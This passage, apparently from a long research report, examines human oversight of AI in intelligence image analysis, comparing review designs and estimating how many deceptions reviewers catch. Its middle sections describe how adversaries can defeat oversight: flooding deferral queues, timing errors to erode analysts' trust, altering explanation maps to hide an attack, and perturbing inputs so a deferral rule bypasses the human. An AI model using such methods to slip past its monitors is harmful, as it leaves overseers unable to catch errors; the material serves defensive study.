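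The evidence for judging first is encouraging but comes from other fields. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. Evidence is mixed on double reading, in which two people search the same material. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which double reading reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not, and notes that the method may be prohibitively expensive in practice. Comparing a person's blind reading with a machine's requires only one human reader per item, but that reader still has to search the whole image.

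How the agency words the task may also matter. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers chose the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The tendency to miss rare targets disappeared, but it returned in a later study that also asked people whether the chosen item was really a target. Airports can't use the first method because it flags something in every bag, but it might be practical for twenty airfields. Analysts could mark the most suspicious spot in each image, and the agency could order a radar image of that spot instead of asking the same analyst for a yes or no.

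### Comparing the designs

The ratings in the table follow from how each design works. They are not measurements from an intelligence agency.

| Design | Speed | Staffing | Against concealment | Against fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every product | Slow, since every product waits | Very high | Weak unless the system also reports what it did not find | Good if analysts have time and can see the sources |
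| Approve high-consequence products | Fast for most products | Moderate | Weak, but better if the subject determines the rating | Good for the products that analysts check |
| Defer uncertain cases | Fast except for deferred cases | Low to moderate | Catches weak disguises | Catches unconvincing decoys |
| Supervise with power to halt or recall | Fast | Low | Weak, since a hidden squadron looks like a departed one | Catches sudden surges, misses single reports |
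| Random audit | No delay | Low | Measures the miss rate, seldom catches a particular case | Measures the error rate, seldom catches a particular case |
| Blind reading of a priority set | Slow if products wait for the comparison | High for each subject | Strong for listed subjects | Strong for listed subjects |

No design is good in every column, but the designs work at different steps, so an agency can combine them. For the airfield, it could release routine counts automatically under supervision and defer low-scoring detections to analysts. Analysts could also read images of a dozen bomber bases blind, audit a sample of the discarded images from everywhere else, and approve any finished intelligence about what the aircraft are preparing to do. They would then skip most of the volume and focus on the work where an opponent would gain most from deceiving the machine.

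If the agency could add only one safeguard to ordinary approval, blind reading would probably be the best choice, because approval already gives some protection against fabrication but very little against concealment.

### Making analysts think before they approve

Whichever design an agency chooses, analysts may sign off with little review. One remedy is a forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think about the case. Examples from medicine include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

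Buçinca and colleagues tested three such features with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would have fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. In one version, participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain.

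The forcing designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with the designs that only showed an explanation, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so analysts' preferences may be a poor guide to which interface an agency should buy.

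The features helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than people who don't. Intelligence analysts may therefore benefit, since their job attracts people who enjoy such work, but tired or overloaded analysts may benefit less. Later evidence is less positive. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing features failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

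In a reasonable version for imagery, the analyst would count the aircraft before seeing the detector's boxes, but only at important sites. The system should keep the first count even if the analyst later changes it. Managers could then see how often the detector's output led analysts to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make one.

### Testing reviewers with known fakes

Airports have long used threat image projection to keep reviewers looking for rare targets. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common and gives officers feedback they would otherwise seldom get, because real threats are so rare. Officers learn immediately when they have found a test image. Airports also use the results to measure performance, and in the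 American system an officer whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training, according to Becker and colleagues.

Their experiments tested whether such items also help people find the real targets around them. In one, 102 students searched displays for a T among Ls, and the T appeared in only 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target to every 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at items resembling the target they had seen most often in the tests, but did not search more of the display.

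That explains why students became no better at finding one kind of target when all the test items contained the other kind. An agency that seeded its queue only with painted fighters would probably train its analysts to spot those, but not make them any better at finding a bomber under tyres. However, students still got modestly better at finding a target that appeared in only 20% of the test items, so an agency could cover several kinds of deception at once.

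Becker's team also concluded that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. Agencies should therefore seed the discarded images with test targets, as well as the flagged ones. Otherwise, analysts will learn to assume that images without boxes are always empty.

Seeding intelligence data with test items carries a risk that airports largely avoid. A bag with a fictional gun is harmless once the officer has finished with it, but a fictional bomber could end up in a fleet estimate or the training data for a new model. The system has to track each test item and remove it before any product goes out, without showing the analyst which items are tests.

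### Links from claims to sources

An analyst can check a sentence much more easily if it links directly to the document or image behind it. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by a group of practitioners and published in The Cipher Brief, proposes that every piece of information carry a record of its source, the system action that selected it and analysts' decisions about it. For the false story about the bomber squadron, such a record would lead from the weekly assessment to the daily summary, and then to the unnamed resident on the local news site. It would also show that the assessment and the story had a single origin.

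The practitioners do not report an experiment, and they acknowledge that their methods do not yet have a long track record. Research cited in *AI Watchdog* supports the idea indirectly. It found that people verified and corrected an AI's data analysis more successfully when the system split it into separate steps and assumptions that they could edit. Links should help in a similar way, by letting analysts make a series of small comparisons instead of judging a whole report at once.

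The links must lead to original material because, as the same practitioners point out, a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. An analyst could therefore accept a fluent explanation and miss the error. Source links also share the main weakness of reviewing flagged items, because they don't lead to documents the model left out. A list of the documents the system retrieved but did not use would help, at least for subjects where the list was short.

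### Authority to delay

Finding a problem does little good if the product goes out anyway. Some officers doubted Curveball's reports of mobile weapons laboratories, but the claim still appeared in Colin Powell's speech. An analyst with real authority could hold a product until a colleague had traced the source or a satellite had taken another image. If the analyst had not finished by the deadline, the product would wait by default, and a manager who released it would have to sign the decision.

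Extra time alone may not be enough. Becker and colleagues cite research in which making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment was one of a group of features that reduced over-reliance, but participants there had a specific suggestion to think about. Delay is probably most useful when the analyst can use it to get new evidence, such as a radar image of a suspicious aircraft.

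Waiting for an analyst to check a missile warning can do more harm than a false alarm. The agency could release the warning immediately, marked as unchecked, and have the analyst confirm or withdraw it within minutes.

### What practitioners propose

Intelligence officers who have written about the subject tend to favour a gradual move towards supervision. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes three phases. At first, officers oversee AI systems and verify their outputs. Next, they work with AI to develop hypotheses and plan for different scenarios. In the last phase, AI monitors events and develops strategies while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions. Teams of people and machines would act within their own missions without asking superiors for permission.

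The plan recognises that officers will need new skills to evaluate AI outputs, and it would let agencies keep up with growing volumes of data. But Grunspan and colleagues recommend building trust in AI-generated insights and do not discuss false data that arrives through ordinary collection. They rely on cybersecurity to protect the data, which would not stop an adversary from painting an airfield to mislead image analysis. An agency that followed their plan should make each step towards supervising the system depend on how well its officers and models handle deliberately deceptive test cases.

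Martin's view of intelligence as delegation, set out in the same journal in September 2026, also applies within an agency. An agency that uses models for triage and summaries delegates to them the sensing and sense-making that decision-makers entrusted to it. An analyst who reads only the summary is in much the same position as the military planner who cannot see the enemy's missiles. This is a good argument for giving reviewers the original material, because without it their approval adds little that the reader could not have supplied.

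In a November 2026 article for The Washington Institute, Brennan says analysts should know when to question a machine's recommendations. This is difficult because analysts add no protection unless they question some recommendations, but they lose the speed of automation if they question them all. Disagreements between sensors and low scores on seeded test items would give analysts better cues than a general instruction to be sceptical.

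The practitioners in The Cipher Brief would use machines for high-volume triage and flagging and leave judgement to analysts, who would accept the result, challenge it or add context. They would also record each judgement as a probability and never revise it, so that the agency can score it once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gave an event an 80% chance would score 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it did not.

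Scoring would show which analysts and sources to trust, but an agency can score only the questions whose answers it eventually learns. A judgement based on an undiscovered deception would be scored as correct. Dividing the work between analysts and the system would not help against concealment either if analysts saw only what the system had flagged.

### Does supervision at scale become nominal?

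Critics of the war in Iran argue that people can remain formally in charge without really checking anything. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, they warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Former officials told Newsweek that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, in *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, describes the risk that operators will increasingly validate a model's logic instead of challenging it independently.

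Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, worried that officers might rely too heavily on the software and stop checking its advice. Both could be right, because an officer can make the final decision without checking the advice behind it.

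The pace of the strikes does not show whether people had time to check each target seriously. American forces carried out 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. Tech Brew reported that about 20 people identified the targets. If they shared the work equally, each would have had 25 targets in an eight-hour day, or about 19 minutes per target, which is enough for a serious check. But they would also have had to use that time to consider targets that nobody struck and do the rest of their jobs.

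The war's worst known error does not provide clear evidence either. An American cruise missile strike on 28 February 2026 hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association says it is unclear whether AI played a role.

Incentives may matter as much as time. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. An intelligence agency that rewarded analysts for the number of products they approved would create a similar problem, because a reviewer who stopped one false report would appear less productive than a colleague who approved fifty without reading them.

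An agency can check whether its supervision is nominal by measuring how many false items planted as tests reviewers reject, how long they spend on each product, how often they open the original source, and whether anyone has ever used the power to halt the system. A very low rejection rate is ambiguous, because it could mean that the model is excellent. But if reviewers also approve most of the planted fakes, their review provides almost no protection.

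## What happens when the adversary plans for the human reviewer?

An adversary who knows that analysts check a model's output can plan for the analysts as well as the model. The adversary might waste their time, change how far they trust the model, mislead them about the reasons for its output, or keep an item from reaching them. A fully automated system has none of these weak points because it has no reviewer. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure human oversight of AI*, therefore call human oversight a new "attack surface", a set of points where an opponent can attack a system.

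Most of these researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and their analysis is theoretical. It starts from four things a reviewer needs: an understanding of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. An opponent could disable the reviewer's network to prevent intervention, or bribe the reviewer to corrupt their intentions. Ordinary security measures such as intrusion detection and staff training address threats like these, but they help much less when an opponent reaches analysts through the images and documents the agency deliberately collects. The table lists four weaknesses an opponent could exploit this way.

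| Weak point | What can go wrong | Main countermeasure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | Doubtful items fill the queue | Reserve time for priority sites and watch for surges | Conceptual argument, simulation |
| Trust in the model | Analysts rely on it too much or too little | Measure its errors by site and type | Simulation, one experiment with people |
| Explanations | An explanation hides the reason for an error | Check the original item and a second sensor | Demonstration on images, no results from users |
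| The deferral rule | The model keeps a case that an analyst should see | Robust training, plus referrals that ignore the score | Theory, tests without human experts |

Research on these problems is scarce. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They narrowed the list to 5,719 papers by looking for words such as "human" and "trust" in titles and abstracts, then used software to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics and checked the results by hand. None of the nine fell under the heading "human-in-the-loop". The software may have missed relevant papers, but even if it missed nine out of ten, they would still make up less than 1% of the list.

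### Using up reviewers' time

An adversary can overload human reviewers without making the model give a wrong answer. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022) describes inputs that make a model uncertain, so that it passes more cases to people. An agency can add computers much faster than it can add trained analysts, so a flood of doubtful cases uses up analysts' time, which is the scarcer resource. Reviewers then have less time for each case and may become tired, stressed and more likely to make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, an automated passport gate refers so many travellers to border officers that the officers neglect other work.

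The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Tag and colleagues list how vulnerable real teams are as a question for future research. The mechanism is plausible, though, because deferral sends uncertain cases to a person. If odd markings at dozens of minor airfields made a detector uncertain, analysts could spend the day reviewing those airfields and have little time left for the bomber base.

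Tag and colleagues suggest monitoring reviewers' workload as well as the computers', possibly with sensors that detect stress or loss of attention. They also propose inserting questions with known answers and looking for unexpected changes in a reviewer's past decisions. When reviewers are overloaded, the system could interrupt them less or give them more help from AI. Giving them more AI help is risky during an attack, because it makes analysts depend more on the model that the opponent is trying to exploit.

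A deferral rule that accounts for workload has a similar problem. The agency could increase the rule's penalty for asking an analyst as the queue grows, but the model would then decide more of the doubtful cases itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found in a simulation that sending fewer routine items to a tiring reviewer delayed overload but did not prevent it.

A better safeguard is to reserve some analysts' time for important sites, so that a surge elsewhere cannot use it up. The agency can also group similar cases. If 40 airfields suddenly show the same strange marking, one analyst can examine a few examples and warn the others. The surge is itself a sign of possible deception, so a supervisor should see it immediately. Cases that nobody has time to check should never count as approved.

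### Changing how much analysts trust the model

Reviewers remember how a model has performed, and an opponent can influence that memory. Fan and colleagues simulated a person who completed ten tasks in a row with a model's help. The person relied on the model while their trust in it stayed above a threshold, and otherwise decided alone. Trust fell after the model made errors and recovered when it did well.

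The timing of the attacks mattered. Two attacks in ten tasks did the most damage. Further attacks added little and sometimes reduced it, because the simulated person stopped relying on the model and its later errors no longer affected the decisions.

This result depends partly on the numbers that Fan and colleagues chose. In the main simulation, the person was right 90% of the time and the unattacked model 80%, so a person who lost trust in the model made better decisions. If an agency's detector counts ordinary aircraft more accurately than a tired analyst does, an opponent could benefit from destroying trust in it. The simulated attacker also knew exactly how the person's trust worked, and the attacks never fooled the person directly. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that people's real reliance on AI varies far more than their fixed rules allow.

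Some evidence comes from human subjects. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, analysed results from 225 online workers who identified birds with help from a model that was 96% accurate on unaltered pictures. In the first 16 tasks, the researchers made the model err on five pictures, which were ones people usually find easy for some workers and a random selection for others. In the last ten tasks, there were no attacks and the model was always right.

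Workers who had seen the model fail on easy pictures agreed with it less often in the last ten tasks. The effect was statistically significant but small, with the choice of pictures explaining about 2% of the variation. The difference in reported trust fell just short of significance. The groups did not differ significantly in how often workers switched to the model's answer after initially disagreeing with it. Every group experienced attacks, so the experiment compared two ways of damaging trust and could not measure the total damage. Lu and colleagues also tested strategies for choosing when to attack, but only on simulated people.

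This suggests that a crude decoy could help an opponent even if every analyst spots it, because it gives analysts a reason to dismiss the detector's later alerts. The opposite danger is that analysts check less carefully after a long run of good results.

An agency can guard against both dangers without asking analysts to trust the model more or less in general. It can use seeded test items to measure the model's current error rate and report it separately for each site and type of object, because a detector that accepts painted jets at Belbek may still be good at finding real bombers elsewhere. Managers should also keep the rate of checks steady when the model has been doing well. Fan and colleagues suggest making some checks random, so that an opponent cannot predict when a person will look.

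### Misleading explanations

Some image-analysis tools show an explanation map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer. Such a map can help an analyst recognise a decoy, but only if the opponent has not altered the map as well.

*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023), a short paper funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, warns image analysts about this problem. It cites earlier work in which researchers changed a model's explanation without changing its answer. It also shows two maps for altered images, one that reveals the object the model wrongly identifies and one that, after further manipulation, hides it. An analyst who relied on the second map would have less reason to suspect an attack.

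An intruder who can edit image files is the most obvious threat here. The paper does not show that someone who can only paint tarmac could control the map as precisely. It also reports no results from analysts, so it is unclear how often a false map would change their judgement. McCoppin and colleagues present a prototype tool for studying such questions. Its users sort images into "poisoned" and "benign" groups.

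They suggest comparing the explanation with a model of human attention, which predicts where people would look in the same picture. If people would look at the aircraft's tail but the explanation highlights a patch of empty tarmac, the disagreement could indicate tampering, a faulty model or an object that doesn't stand out. However, McCoppin and colleagues note that models of attention are also vulnerable to attack. Some explanation methods resist manipulation better, but analysts still face problems with unfamiliar kinds of objects.

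Analysts can most safely use an explanation map as a suggestion about where to look. It can give them a reason to doubt a detection, but a reassuring map should not count as evidence that the detection is right. For that evidence, they need the original image and preferably a radar image of the same place.

### Protecting the deferral rule

An adversarial input can also change who decides a case. Suppose a detector would misidentify a painted fighter, but an analyst would recognise the paint, and the deferral rule would normally send the image to the analyst. If a small change to the image makes the rule send it to the detector instead, the analyst cannot prevent the error. An opponent might also steer cases towards the least reliable expert.

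*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* proposes a defence called SARD, for situations in which the main model and the experts already exist and only the rule for choosing between them has to learn. Ordinary training looks at who gets the original item. SARD also considers who would get slightly altered versions of it. With one detector, $D$, and one analyst, $A$, the loss it aims to reduce is:

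$$\tilde{\ell}(r,x) = c_A \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \gamma} \mathbf{1}[r(x') \neq D] \;+\; c_D \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \gamma} \mathbf{1}[r(x') \neq A]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is any version that differs from it by at most $\gamma$, and $r(x')$ is the rule's choice of detector or analyst for that version. $c_D$ and $c_A$ are the costs of letting the detector and the analyst answer. As before, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

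Suppose the detector would be wrong about the painted fighter, for a loss of 1, and the analyst would be right but take time counted as a loss of 0.05. A rule that sends every version within the limit to the analyst has a loss of 0.05, while a rule that sends the original to the analyst but some altered version to the detector has a loss of 1.05. Ordinary training would give both rules a loss of 0.05 because both send the original image to the analyst.

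Minimising this loss directly takes too much computation, so SARD uses a smoother substitute. For each possible decision-maker $j$, it calculates:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\rho},x,j\right) + \nu \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \gamma} \big\lVert \Delta_s(x',j)-\Delta_s(x,j) \big\rVert_2$$

The rule gives each decision-maker a score, $s$, and chooses the one with the highest score. The first part of the loss is an ordinary training loss for choosing $j$ on the original image. The second part grows if a small change to the image could shift the gaps between the score of $j$ and the other scores, which are listed in $\Delta_s$. The settings $\rho$ and $\nu$ balance accuracy on normal images against stability. SARD gives more weight to choosing $j$ when the alternatives would have worse consequences.

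The mathematical guarantee, called consistency, is that as training brings the substitute loss close to its minimum, the robust loss also approaches its lowest achievable level. For the common logistic version, if the main model is within $\epsilon_0$ of its best possible performance and the substitute loss is within $\epsilon_1$ of its minimum, the robust loss is within about $\epsilon_0 + 0.69\,\epsilon_1$ of its own minimum. The proof assumes, among other things, that the available rules are flexible enough to include a stable one.

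This guarantee applies to average performance on items like those in training, so it does not ensure that a particular image of an airfield will reach an analyst. It covers only changes within $\gamma$, and the lowest achievable loss may still be high. It also assumes that an attack changes only who makes the decision, while the model and the experts answer as they would have on the original. In practice, a change that misleads the rule could easily mislead the detector too.

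*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) dropped part of that assumption. It trained the model and the deferral rule together and tested attacks that could change both the model's answer and the choice of who answers. The table shows both papers' results against attacks designed to cause any error rather than a chosen outcome. The scores are percentage accuracy, except for object detection, which uses average precision.

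| Test | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, no attack | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARD, photographs in 100 classes | 72.8 | 17.2 | 67.0 | 49.8 |
| SARD, object detection | 44.4 | 9.7 | 43.9 | 39.0 |
| Joint training, photographs in 10 classes | 82.7 | 27.5 | 75.6 | 52.0 |
| Joint training, skin images | 83.4 | 30.8 | 81.8 | 71.1 |

Of the tests, object detection is the closest to finding aircraft. In that test, SARD kept most of its performance under attack and lost only half a point on unaltered images. The loss on unaltered images was larger for ordinary photographs, at about six points for SARD and seven for joint training. When attackers steered the 100-class photographs towards a deliberately weak expert, SARD's accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 13.4% for the ordinary method.

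These experts were either other models or simulated answers with a fixed chance of being right, so the tests did not cover human fatigue or loss of trust. In the 100-class SARD test, consulting an expert carried no penalty, so the results do not show whether the method would prevent overload. Joint training also takes much more computation. With ten classes, three experts and a ten-step search for harmful changes, each training example would need 131 passes through the network instead of one.

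In the joint-training tests on images, attackers could change each pixel value by no more than 8 out of 255. Tyres placed on a bomber change many pixels by far more. The evidence also comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers, and Montreuil and colleagues knew of no work on robust deferral besides the earlier paper.

Robust deferral is therefore promising against subtle changes to image files, but an agency should not rely on it alone. Some images should go to analysts regardless of the model's score, as happens with blind reading of priority sites and random audits. An opponent who alters an aircraft's appearance cannot change where the base is, so images of a priority site would still reach analysts.

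### Does a reviewer still raise the opponent's costs?

Defenders of human review can reply that all these attacks require more work from the opponent. Fan and colleagues argue that an attack that fools the model is "only halfway successful" if a person can still reject the model's answer. In their simulation, attacks did less damage when the person was more accurate or needed more confidence before relying on the model. A painted fighter has to fool the detector and also avoid being found by an analyst looking for its shadow, which is harder than fooling the detector alone.

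Even a tired reviewer may be better than none. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), another simulation, modelled people approving an AI agent's actions. It found that, under an assumed model of fatigue, asking a person to approve every action let fewer attacks through than asking for no approvals. This supports the argument but doesn't show how real analysts would perform.

The argument that an adversary must fool both the model and the analyst is strongest for fabrication. For concealment, fooling the model may be enough, since no reviewer sees an image that triage discards. Fooling the model can also make it easier to fool an analyst who trusts it.

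An opponent who wants to exploit reviewers' fatigue or trust also has to learn how they are reacting, which is difficult. Fan and colleagues gave their simulated attacker full knowledge of the process, and Lu and colleagues' simulated attacker could see whether people accepted each answer. A foreign intelligence service would rarely have either advantage. Agencies can make its task harder by keeping reviewers' workloads, error rates and referral thresholds secret. They would still need to test their reviewers against attackers who know all of this, because a leak or a spy could reveal it.

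## How much protection does human review buy?

Human review stops a deception only if an analyst looks at the altered item and then notices that something is wrong. The expected number of manipulations that get through is:

$$U = A \times f \times (1 - v \times c)$$

$A$ is the number of items an opponent has altered, and $f$ is the chance that an alteration fools the model. For items that fool the model, $v$ is the chance that an analyst looks at the item, and $c$ is the chance that the analyst then notices the manipulation. The chance of catching one of these manipulations is therefore $vc$, so analysts who are good at noticing manipulation cannot make up for reviewing the wrong items. If they notice every manipulation they see but see only a tenth of those that fool the model, 90% of those still get through.

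### Measuring what reviewers notice

An agency has to measure $c$ on items that fooled the model. An analyst's overall accuracy is usually higher than $c$, because some items are hard for both the analyst and the model, and because the model's mistake can influence the analyst.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, illustrated the difference with invented but realistic numbers for doctors who read mammograms with help from detection software. In their example, the software missed 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. The table shows how often the doctors missed a cancer.

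| Cases | Share of all cancers | Software marked the cancer | Software missed the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 20% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, these doctors would find about 77% of cancers. But most of the cancers that the software missed were difficult, and the doctors would find only 39% of those. An agency that used the first figure for $c$ would think its reviewers were twice as effective as they were.

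Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 10% of fabrications and an analyst wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%, so the analyst catches 95% of the fabrications that fooled the model. If, with the same error rates, every fabrication that fools the analyst also fools the model, both accept 5%, and the analyst catches only half of those that fooled the model ($c$ = 50%).

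Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much people's errors overlap with a model's, whereas Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of language models. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system's planned action was unsafe. Majority-style votes by three people were right 62.5% of the time overall, but only 36.7% of the time on questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong. When people first saw up to three candidate answers from the model, their accuracy on the questions it got wrong fell to 20.6%.

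The researchers did not assign people to these conditions at random, and they chose questions that models find hard. A missing shadow may be much easier to notice. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern. Seeing the model's two candidate answers helped people when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong.

Even so, people may be a better second check than another model. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that an AI's advice is less useful when it overlaps with what the person already knows, and that people can misuse the advice by treating it as independent of their own knowledge.

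*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a practical way for hospitals to measure shared errors. Clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, the model diagnoses the same cases, and evaluators count how often one or both are wrong. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, the model is wrong on 75 and the clinicians are also wrong on 15 of those, so $c$ is 80%, while the clinicians' overall accuracy is 90.5%.

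An intelligence agency could do the same with seeded test items, since it knows which ones it altered. About 100 items that fooled the detector would usually be enough to estimate $c$ to within ten percentage points. Proving that the errors are independent takes far more data. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass their proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

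### One day's images

In an illustrative example, an agency receives 10,000 images a day. An opponent has altered 20 of them, ten to hide something real and ten to show something false. Each alteration has a 60% chance of fooling the detector, so on average six of each kind succeed. The detector flags 300 images, including the six successful fabrications, and discards the other 9,700, including the six successful concealments.

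Analysts can read 400 images a day. The share of manipulations they notice in the images they read, $c$, is 50% if they have already seen the detector's answer and 80% if they haven't. Both values are higher than Shi and colleagues' results suggest, but the proportional drop after seeing the detector's answer is similar.

| Arrangement | Fabrications caught | Concealments caught | Manipulations that get through |
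|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Check flagged images | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Read flagged images blind | 4.8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Check flagged images, read 100 random discards blind | 3 | 0.05 | 8.95 |
| Check flagged images, read 100 priority discards blind | 3 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Read flagged images and 100 priority discards blind | 4.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

Human reviewers who check only the flagged images catch a quarter of the successful manipulations. Even perfect reviewers would catch only half, because the other half hide objects from the system, which then discards those images without review.

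Reading flagged images blind helps more, but analysts who know that every image in the queue contains a detection are not fully blind, so the agency would have to mix in discarded images. It should also not show the model the analyst's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model listed all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first.

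The 100 spare readings are best used on discarded images from important sites. The example assumes that there are no more than 100 of these images a day and that they contain four of the six successful concealments. Reading them all catches 3.2 concealments a day, about 65 times as many as reading 100 discards at random. This approach would catch none if the opponent moved all its concealments to other sites.

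### Finding a campaign

A random audit gives the agency only about a 0.8% chance of catching any particular concealment, since analysts read about 1% of discards and notice 80% of the concealments they see. Over 30 days, however, the opponent would successfully conceal something in 180 images. The chance of catching at least one is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.00825)^{180} \approx 77\%$$

A single discovery could be very valuable, because analysts who learn what the disguise looks like can search older images for it. If reviewers noticed only half of the concealments they saw, the chance of a discovery would still be about 61%. But if the opponent successfully concealed only one image a day, the chance would be about 22%, even with the better reviewers.

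An audit of a quiet month is also weak evidence about a future crisis. An opponent may save its best disguise for when fooling the agency matters most, and no audit can find a trick the opponent has not yet used.

### When the queue grows

Suppose the detector starts flagging 1,000 images a day, perhaps because the opponent has made many scenes ambiguous. If analysts use all 400 readings on a random selection of the flagged images, they see only 40% of the fabrications in the queue. They then catch 1.2 fabrications instead of 3 and have no time left to check discarded images.

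If the agency reserved 100 readings for the priority sites, analysts would catch 0.9 fabrications and 3.2 concealments a day, for a total of 4.1 manipulations instead of 1.2.

### What review costs

If each reading takes five minutes, reading the 300 images flagged each day takes 25 hours, or about eight hours for each fabrication caught. Reading the priority discards takes about two and a half hours per concealment caught, and reading random discards takes about 170 hours.

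A blind reading will usually take longer than checking a box. With these values of $c$, it catches 1.6 times as many manipulations. If it takes more than 1.6 times as long, analysts who are short of time would catch more manipulations by checking boxes.

Analysts also overrule correct outputs. If the other 294 flagged images are all correct and analysts wrongly reject 1% of them, the agency loses about three correct detections a day, the same as the number of fabrications analysts catch. If they reject 5%, it loses almost 15. A real queue would also contain ordinary detector errors for analysts to catch, so review would do somewhat better than in this example.

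Shi and colleagues' results show that human review can introduce more errors than it corrects. People were right when Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, but wrong when Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so letting people decide every answer would have reduced accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when only one of them had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, but the researchers' automatic methods for choosing between the answers did slightly worse on average than the better source alone.

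Broader evidence also suggests that the final decision should not always go to a person. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and together they were 69% accurate. For bird photographs, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate, and together they were 90% accurate. People who are good at a task may be better at judging when to trust a model on it.

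*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's newer analysis of generative AI, found the same average loss. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, but the analysis does not establish that the division of work caused the improvement.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 medical cases in which combined answers from people and AI models were more accurate than answers from either alone, because people and models made different errors. Combining answers differs from showing an analyst the machine's answer and asking for approval. None of these results came from tests in which an opponent tried to fool the model, so they are better evidence of the drawbacks of review on ordinary items than of its protection against deception.

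Holding a flagged product for review is worthwhile if:

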